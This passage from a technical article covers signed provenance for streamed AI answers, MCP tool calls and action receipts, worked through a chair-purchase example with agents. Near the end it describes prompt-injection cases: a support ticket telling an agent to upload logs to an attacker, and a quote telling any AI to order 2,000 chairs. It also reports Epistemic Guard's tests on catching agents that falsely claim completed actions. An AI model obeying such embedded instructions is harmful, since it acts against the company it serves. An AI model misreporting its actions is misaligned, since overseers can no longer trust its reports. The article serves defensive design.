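*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a signature format for the APIs of hosted models. It uses a hash chain like the one above, starting from a hash of the request. The provider signs the final value and can also sign earlier checkpoints. One signature after piece 20 is enough to verify the first 20 pieces and their order.

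Guan also defines the results that a receiver's software should report. After a valid checkpoint, for example, the answer so far is a "verified prefix". If the stream then ends without its final signature, the result changes to "truncated after verified prefix". This is more informative than a pass or fail, because a host program can keep the verified part and still treat the answer as incomplete.

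Checkpoints work only if the stream arrives exactly as the provider sent it. If a company's proxy removes confidential names or merges two pieces into one, the receiver can't use the checkpoints and has to wait until the end, when a series of signed statements can link the rewritten answer to the provider's complete original. Companies that filter model output would therefore often be unable to verify an answer early.

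According to Guan's comparison of related technologies, C2PA has no rules for streamed chunks. This is too sweeping, because version 2.3, which the paper cites, contains the live-video methods. Those methods don't cover streamed text, though.

*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) addresses gateways, which pass a customer's requests to one of several model providers. The paper's gateway software runs in a protected area of the server's hardware and encrypts each piece of the answer for the customer. The encryption also lets the customer check that the pieces are authentic and in order. At the end, the software signs a closing record containing a hash of the complete answer. The hash covers the text as one continuous series of bytes so that, unlike with AEX, regrouping the pieces doesn't change it.

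Both papers report small delays, although the tests ran on single computers with simulated model services:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| AEX, median time to verify a stream with a checkpoint | 0.843 ms |
| Gateway, added 95th-percentile response time, one request at a time | 0.442 ms |
| Gateway, added 95th-percentile response time, answer in 1 piece | 0.336 ms |
| Gateway, added 95th-percentile response time, answer in 128 pieces | 2.101 ms |
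| Gateway, last piece to verified closing record, 95th percentile | 0.379 ms |

The gateway's added times include encryption and checks on which provider it may use, so signing accounts for only part of them. They exclude the time added by running in protected hardware. Wang and Tian separately measured a 95th-percentile signing time of 0.107 milliseconds, so signing all 50 pieces of the summary would take about 5 milliseconds. In their trial with a real model, complete answers took about 3.3 seconds. Speed is therefore a weak reason not to sign each piece if the key is on the same machine. A remote signing service could be much slower, because every signature would require a network request.

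### Acting on unfinished content

A viewer who sees a warning after a bad video segment has usually lost only a few seconds. In Kirk Haller's demonstration of the session-key method, the player flags the segment but doesn't block playback by default. An agent's host program should be stricter, holding back each piece until the signature check passes and stopping at the first failure. But by then the agent may already have acted on the earlier pieces.

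An unfinished answer can mislead even when every piece of it is signed and genuine. Suppose the company dropped the PDF and had the writing agent stream its recommendation to the purchasing agent as text. One piece ends with "order 20" and the next begins with "0 chairs". Both have valid records, but a purchasing agent that acted after the first would order 20 chairs instead of 200. A later sentence could also reverse an earlier one. For example, the writing agent could say that supplier B is the cheapest, then add that it can't deliver until March.

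Wang and Tian let an application show text as it arrives but require irreversible actions to wait for the closing record. For the purchase, the agent could look up supplier B's delivery terms while the recommendation was still arriving, but it couldn't place the order. In their trial, the first part of an answer arrived after about 1.3 seconds, and waiting for the rest would take about two seconds more. That delay is worth accepting to avoid a mistake on a 17,700-euro order.

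It isn't always obvious which actions can be reversed. Even creating a basket in a shop's system might cause the shop to reserve stock, and the agent can't take back a question it has sent to a supplier. The host program should therefore keep a list of the actions the agent may take early and make all others wait.

It should also track work based on unconfirmed text. If the writing agent has drafted half a memo when the research summary fails its final check, the company needs to discard the draft and anything made from it. Ingredient records could identify the affected files if the host program created those records while the stream was still arriving.

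### Cancelled, retried and revised answers

Unlike a live broadcast, which normally runs until it ends, an agent's answer may stop early because a user cancels it or because the receiving agent already has what it needs. The receiver then has genuine pieces but no closing record, just as it would if an attacker had cut the connection. The sender could distinguish a cancellation from an attack by signing a record such as "cancelled after piece 25". If that record doesn't arrive, the receiver should treat the answer as incomplete.

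Retries can cause a more serious error. Suppose the connection to the model fails after piece 20, and the host program asks again and gets an answer that recommends a different supplier. If the host program continued the numbering at 21 under the same session key, the receiver could join the beginning of one answer to the end of another, and every check would pass. Each attempt should have its own identifier in the signed records, and the receiver should discard the pieces from the failed attempt. Wang and Tian avoid the problem by letting the gateway try another provider only before it has sent any of the answer. If the stream fails later, the request ends without a closing record.

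Some applications also replace text they have already sent, such as when a filter flags it or the agent finds a mistake. If piece 30 corrects the price in piece 10, both pieces remain valid, and neither the hashes nor the sequence numbers show that one replaces the other. The sender would need to send a signed correction that names the earlier piece, and a receiver that had already used the old price would have to redo its work.

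Once the answer is final, the host program can give the whole text an ordinary manifest. If the final version differs from what the agent streamed, the host program can save the streamed version and record it as the `parentOf` ingredient. An auditor could then see both the price the purchasing agent first received and the corrected price.

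## Interactive tool calls and the assumptions they break

Even a streamed summary ends up as a finished text that a manifest can describe. A tool call fits C2PA's design less well because its result answers one request from one caller at one time. C2PA designed manifests for published media, and several assumptions that normally hold for a published photograph are false for supplier B's quote or the company's order.

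### A photograph and a quote

A news photograph is for anyone who wants to see it, so its manifest doesn't need to name a recipient. But Supplier B's quote is meant for one company and may include a discount. If another buyer got hold of the signed quote, nothing in the manifest would show that the offer was for somebody else.

The meaning of a quote also depends on the request it answers, which isn't true of the photograph. Suppose the research agent's request gives a delivery address in Hamburg, and supplier B's price includes transport there. The result repeats the item and quantity but has no field for the address, so someone who sees only the signed result can't tell what the price covers.

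A photograph's manifest rarely becomes wrong with age, because the date the picture was taken doesn't change. But a price returned by a tool call can be out of date the next morning, even if its bytes are the same.

Opening a photograph does not cause anything by itself, but the order for 200 chairs commits the company to paying 17,700 euros. If a program sends the same request twice, the company may get 400 chairs.

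Finally, C2PA's warnings are for a person, who can decide to stop, whereas nobody watches most tool calls.

### Yesterday's quote as today's answer

Suppose the research agent asks supplier B for a quote on Monday and receives a signed offer of 88.50 euros a chair. The company puts off the purchase. By Tuesday supplier B has raised its price to 94 euros. The research agent sends the same request again, but a proxy between the two returns Monday's quote. The proxy might have a badly configured cache, or an attacker might control it. Security researchers call this a replay, the reuse of a genuine message where it doesn't belong.

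The research agent's host program checks the quote and finds nothing wrong:

| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hard binding | Pass | These are the bytes that supplier B signed on Monday |
| Signature | Pass | Nobody has changed the manifest |
| Certificate | Pass | It is in force, and its issuer is on the trust list and hasn't revoked it |

If the manifest has a time-stamp, it gives Monday's date, but C2PA doesn't treat a day-old signature as too old. An attacker could also swap in a time-stamp from Tuesday, using the weakness that the April 2026 security analysis demonstrated with an image. The memo would then recommend supplier B at 17,700 euros when the chairs cost 18,800. After a price cut, an attacker could replay the older, higher quote to make another supplier look cheaper.

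### Tying an answer to its request

The host program could catch the replay if supplier B signed a few more facts with each quote. Before calling the tool, the host program would pick a random number, to be used only once, and send it with the request. Supplier B's software would copy the number into the quote's manifest and add a hash of the request, the name of the recipient and a time limit. Monday's manifest might contain this custom assertion:

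```json
{
  "com.example.answer": {
    "request_hash": "...",
    "one_time_number": "7c1e...",
    "recipient": "Example Ltd, purchasing department",
    "valid_until": "2026-11-30T18:00:00Z"
  }
}
```

On Tuesday the host program compares these fields with the request it has just sent. The recipient matches, and so does the request hash, because the tool and its arguments are the same as on Monday. But the one-time number is different and the time limit has passed, so the host program rejects the quote.

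Other mix-ups need other fields:

| Quote that the host program receives or uses | Request hash | One-time number | Recipient | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's quote, in answer to the same request on Tuesday | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Today's quote for a different delivery address | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Today's quote to another customer for the same chairs and address | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it |
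| The right quote, used for an order next week | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |

The one-time number provides most of the protection, but only the program that sent the request has a record of which number to expect. The purchasing agent receives the quote two hops later. Its host program can check the recipient and the time limit by itself, but it needs the original request to check the other two fields. The research agent's host program could sign that request and record it as an ingredient of the summary.

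The number must also be unpredictable. If the host program counted upwards, an attacker could ask supplier B for a quote under the next number and save the answer for later.

C2PA allows all of this in a custom assertion, and supplier B should put it among the created assertions so that B vouches for the content. But an ordinary validator would confirm only that nobody had altered the assertion, and would still report Monday's quote as trusted. The buyer's host program therefore has to make the comparisons. The program should also reject any quote that lacks the assertion, since someone could have redacted it to remove a time limit.

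A camera signs a picture once for everybody who will ever see it, but Supplier B would have to sign a new manifest for every request. It would also need a signing key that its online server can use at any moment.

### The July 2026 release of MCP

In July 2026, Model Context Protocol dropped its opening handshake and session identifier. Each request now carries the protocol version, client name and client capabilities, so any copy of supplier B's server can answer it.

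Siddique argues in the Agentic AI Foundation's essay on the release that this makes evidence about individual calls the natural choice. Under the old design, at least one component could see a whole session. Now the request for a quote and the order may go to different machines, and no component necessarily sees both. Evidence that outsiders could check still has to be built, because the release doesn't provide it.

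Siddique presents cMCP, an open-source gateway that checks each tool call against a written policy and allows it, blocks it or redacts part of it. The gateway runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't read or change. The processor signs a statement of which code and policy it loaded, and the gateway signs a record of the calls. However, Siddique notes that researchers have extracted the processor's signing keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems with equipment costing less than $1,000, although an attacker needs physical access to the machine.

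cMCP was a developer preview at the time of the essay. By default it produces one record per session, and a company has to configure it to produce one per call. The record covers which tools the agent called and how the policy decided each call, but not yet the tool server's own response. It could therefore show that the research agent called supplier B's tool under an approved policy, but not that the answer was a day old.

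Another change in the release affects how to compute the request hash. If supplier B's tool needs a delivery address, it can return a result marked `input_required`, and the client then repeats the call with the address attached. The final price depends on the address, so the hash has to cover the repeated call as well as the first. According to the post on the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server may ask such questions only while it is handling a client's request, so every question at least belongs to a call.

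The server can also give the client a block of data called `requestState` to return with the repeated call. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, servers must treat this data as if an attacker controlled it, and must protect its integrity when it affects authorization, access to resources or business logic. The specification leaves the policy on replays to developers. If supplier B stored a discount in the data without a time limit, a client could return Monday's discount on Tuesday and the data would still pass an integrity check.

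The release does include a time limit for some responses. The `ttlMs` field gives how long a response stays fresh, in milliseconds, and `cacheScope`, according to Google, indicates whether the response is safe to cache across users. These fields apply to lists of tools, prompts and resources and to the contents of a resource, but the release doesn't name tool call results among them. Supplier B could set a lifetime for a price list published as a resource, but would have to put the lifetime of an individual quote in the quote itself.

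The Model Context Protocol (MCP) probably won't add signed results soon. Its August 2026 roadmap has five priority areas, one of which covers agent identity and proof that a caller holds a particular key. The roadmap doesn't list plans for signed results or receipts, and maintainers spend less time on proposals outside the priority areas.

### Receipts for actions

When the purchasing agent places the order, it produces no finished file for a manifest to describe. A hard binding could cover the JSON request, but the company would have the same valid manifest whether the shop accepted the order, refused it or never received it. A program can instead sign a receipt, which is a record that a particular call or decision took place.

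The receipt needs more than a hash of the final call, because that call might contain only a basket identifier. A useful receipt from the shop would list the item, quantity, price and order number. It would also include the one-time number from the company's request, so nobody could present an old receipt as proof of a new order.

That number can prevent double orders too. Suppose the connection breaks just after the purchasing agent sends the order. The agent has no confirmation that it bought the chairs, and if it tries again it may buy them twice. If its host program repeats the call with the same number, the shop can recognise the repeat and return the first receipt. To do this, all the copies of the shop's server must share a list of the numbers they have received. MCP itself no longer requires shared storage between servers, but a shop still needs it for this protection.

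A receipt's value also depends on who signs it. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) lists the possible signers as the agent that makes the call, the party that delegated the work, the service that receives the call, and a mediator between agent and tool. For the order, the shop's signature is worth the most because the shop has to deliver. A receipt that only the company signed would show what the company believed it had ordered.

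### Published designs

XAIP Receipts is an Internet-Draft, a document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. A draft is valid for at most six months. This one and the next two are individual drafts, which means that no IETF working group has adopted them, and none of them is a standard.

*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes a receipt for the decision to allow or block a call. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) would add a signature to every MCP message. The fourth design, described in *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026), already exists as open-source software. It uses a proxy that signs records of tool calls and a checker that compares an agent's statements with those records.

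| Design | What it signs | Who signs | What it leaves out | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farley's decision receipts | The tool's name, the decision and the time, with an optional hash of the policy | The software that applies the policy | Whether the tool ran, and a one-time number unless the developer adds one | Individual draft, informational, expires March 2027 |
| Sharif's MCPS | A hash of the message, a one-time number, the sender's identifier and the time | Whoever sends the message | Which request a result answers, beyond a short identifier | Individual draft that aims to become a standard, expires February 2027 |
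| xkumakichi's XAIP receipts | The agent, caller and tool name, hashes of the input and output, and the outcome | The agent, and optionally the caller | A one-time number, and which provider's tool ran | Individual draft, informational, expires January 2027 |
| Maxwell's Epistemic Guard | The tool's name, its arguments, a hash of the output, and whether the call ran and succeeded | A proxy between agent and tool | Whether the tool's answer is true | Version 0.5.2, with a single-author paper |

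Farley warns that an "allow" receipt shows only that a tool call was permitted, not that it was completed. If the purchasing agent's order passed the policy check and the connection then failed, the receipt would still be accurate, but the company would not get its chairs. A deployment that needs proof of the purchase has to issue a second receipt after the call. To protect privacy, the format also forbids including a tool's arguments, so an auditor would have to get the price from somewhere else.

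Each of Farley's receipts can contain a hash of the one before it, so if someone deletes a receipt from the middle of the chain, the next hash doesn't match. But the chain still passes every check if someone deletes the most recent receipts, so an employee could hide the last order of the day. To prevent this, the company would have to keep sending a signed count of its receipts, along with the hash of the latest one, to somebody who won't let the company change it later.

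The draft also defines a receipt for spending authority, which would let the company show supplier B that the order is within budget without revealing the limit. The receipt gives the amount and a band for how much of the budget is used. An order of 17,700 euros against a limit of 20,000 uses 88.5% and falls in the "high" band, which runs from 75% to 100%. If supplier B assumes the company has charged nothing else to that budget, it can work out that the limit is between 17,700 and 23,600 euros, since 17,700/0.75 = 23,600. Supplier B would not learn the exact limit, but it could infer that the company may have money to spare. The fields specific to this receipt don't identify the supplier or the order either, so someone might present it again for another purchase of the same amount.

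MCPS would stop the replay of Monday's quote. By default, recipients reject any message more than five minutes old, allowing a further minute for differences between clocks. They also reject any message whose one-time number they have already seen. Storing these numbers doesn't take much memory. A server that receives 1,000 messages a second would have to remember 360,000 numbers of 16 bytes each, or about 5.8 MB before overhead.

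However, MCPS doesn't fully tie an answer to its request. Each sender chooses the number for its own message, so supplier B's answer doesn't repeat the number the buyer sent. The only link between the answer and the request is the ordinary identifier in the JSON message, which can be as simple as `1`. An attacker who held back one answer could deliver it within six minutes in response to a different request with the same identifier. The short time limit also interferes with later checks, because the purchasing agent may read the quote an hour after it arrived. Farley handles this better by recommending a 24-hour limit for a receipt presented as current permission and no limit for one that an auditor examines as a record of the past.

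A more immediate problem is that the August 2026 draft of MCPS has the client and server agree on security settings during MCP's opening handshake, which MCP's July release had removed. Sharif would have to move the agreement on settings elsewhere for the design to work with the current version of MCP.

XAIP receipts cover a call's result as well as its request, but they identify the tool only by name. If all three suppliers call their tool `get_quote`, the receipt alone can't show which of them quoted 88.50 euros. The optional second signature adds less evidence than it seems to in this purchase, because the company runs both the calling agent and the delegating agent. xkumakichi points out that two signatures from one operator don't amount to two independent observers, and that two separate parties could still collude.

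### What Epistemic Guard's tests found

Epistemic Guard addresses a different failure, in which an agent claims to have done something it didn't do. Its proxy runs outside the agent's process and keeps the signing key there. For each call, the proxy records one of four outcomes: the tool succeeded, the tool reported a failure, the server rejected the call before running it, or the server crashed partway through.

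When the agent writes its reply, a small language model on the same computer looks for statements that an action is complete. For each one, the software then searches for a receipt showing that the matching call succeeded. If the purchasing agent wrote "I have ordered the chairs" after the shop's tool had returned an error, the software would flag the sentence before anyone read it.

The proxy classified all 40 calls correctly in a test with ten examples of each outcome, and the software rejected all 200 receipts that Maxwell had altered. The check on the agent's statements was less reliable. It classified 93.2% of 250 replies correctly, but 100 of those replies came from chats in which the model had no tools. In a separate test on 60 replies that followed real tool calls, it caught 25 of 26 false claims but wrongly flagged 13 of 34 sound replies (38%). It would have wrongly flagged 24 without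 the receipts.

Seven of the 13 false alarms came from honest reports that the agent had tried something and failed. The other six involved tools whose names the software didn't recognise, which could easily happen with a company's own ordering tool.

A false-alarm rate of 38% would be hard to tolerate if false claims were rare. If one reply in 100 contained a false claim and the same error rates held, 1,000 replies would produce about 388 alarms, of which only about 10 would be real. The rate comes from only 34 replies, so it could be far from the true rate. Maxwell accepts the false alarms because each leads to only one retry, while a missed false claim can corrupt later work. That reasoning is weaker for purchases, because an agent that learns its claim has no receipt might place the order again. The host program should therefore let the agent rewrite the message but not repeat the call.

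A receipt can accurately record a false or outdated result. Maxwell notes that a malicious server can return a false success message, which the proxy will then sign. In the replay example, the proxy would correctly record that the tool had returned 88.50 euros, even though the price was a day old. The current version of the proxy also handles only tool servers that run as local programs, so the company would need extra software to connect it to supplier B's remote server.

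### Who should read the verdict

If a developer tells the model about a successful check by adding a line such as "Verified quote from supplier B" to the prompt, anyone can imitate that line. Supplier C could put "Verified quote" at the top of its own unsigned offer, and the model would receive both lines as text.

Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) argue in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that agents can't reliably tell legitimate information from malicious instructions in the data they read. In their example, a customer's support ticket contains instructions for the agent to collect a company's logs and upload them to an attacker's website. The ticket is in the company's genuine support system, and the agent may treat the instructions as part of its job.

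A signature wouldn't help with that ticket or with a quote. Supplier B might honestly sign a quote whose product description includes a customer review containing an instruction for any AI that reads it to order 2,000 chairs. The quote would still pass the signature, request hash and time limit checks. Sharif similarly warns that a valid signature identifies a tool's author but doesn't make the tool safe to run.

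The host program should therefore check the credential and act on the result itself. It is ordinary code, so a sentence in a quote can't persuade it to change its rules, and in MCP it is already the part that enforces permissions. It can withhold any quote that fails from the model. It can then apply a second set of checks before the order goes out:

```text
Send the order only if:
  - the quote's signature, hash and certificate pass
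  - the quote answers a request that this company sent
  - the quote names this company and has not expired
  - the supplier, item, quantity and price match the quote
  - the total is within the spending limit
```

This rule would stop the order for 2,000 chairs and catch the miscopied price of 85.80, because both differ from the signed quote. For an order placed through a basket, the host program would first have to request the basket's contents from the shop. The rule can't detect poor judgement. If a hidden instruction led the model to choose supplier B over a cheaper rival, the order would still match a genuine quote.

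The host program also has to give the model the same copy of the quote that the program checked. The Model Context Protocol roadmap acknowledged that a server's developer can't know which form of a result a client will show the model.

If a manager has to approve the order, the host program should display the verdict and the signed price in its own window. A manager who asks the agent whether the quote is genuine is relying on the same model that a hostile quote may have misled.

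### Evidence and prevention

Rhumb objects in *Signed MCP Receipts Create Evidence After the Call* that a receipt can prove a bad call took place but can't undo it. Many failures happen before the call, for example when a company gives an agent a tool it should never have had, or treats a successful login as permission to use every tool. If the purchasing agent orders the wrong chairs, a signed receipt makes the mistake easier to prove, but the company still has to fix it.

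Rhumb's answer is to use both kinds of protection, limiting an agent's permissions before a call and producing signed evidence afterwards. The evidence from one call can also be a condition for the next. xkumakichi suggests that a payment system could require an agent to present recent receipts before paying, and require two signatures above a certain amount. This would stop some unreliable agents from spending money, but a new agent with no record would need another way to qualify.

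A person can also sign an authorisation before the agent acts. *Agent Delegation Receipts* (Nelson, 2026), an Internet-Draft whose May version expired in November, describes a user-signed receipt that includes a measurement of the model. The system blocks the action if the operator has since substituted a different model. For the chairs, a manager could sign an authorisation with the supplier and the maximum price, and the host program could refuse any order from another supplier or above that price.

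The objection also applies less to signed quotes than to receipts for orders, because a quote arrives before the company has spent anything. If the host program rejects Monday's quote, the research agent can ask again and learn that the price is now 94 euros. A receipt for the order would only help the company dispute the extra 1,100 euros afterwards.
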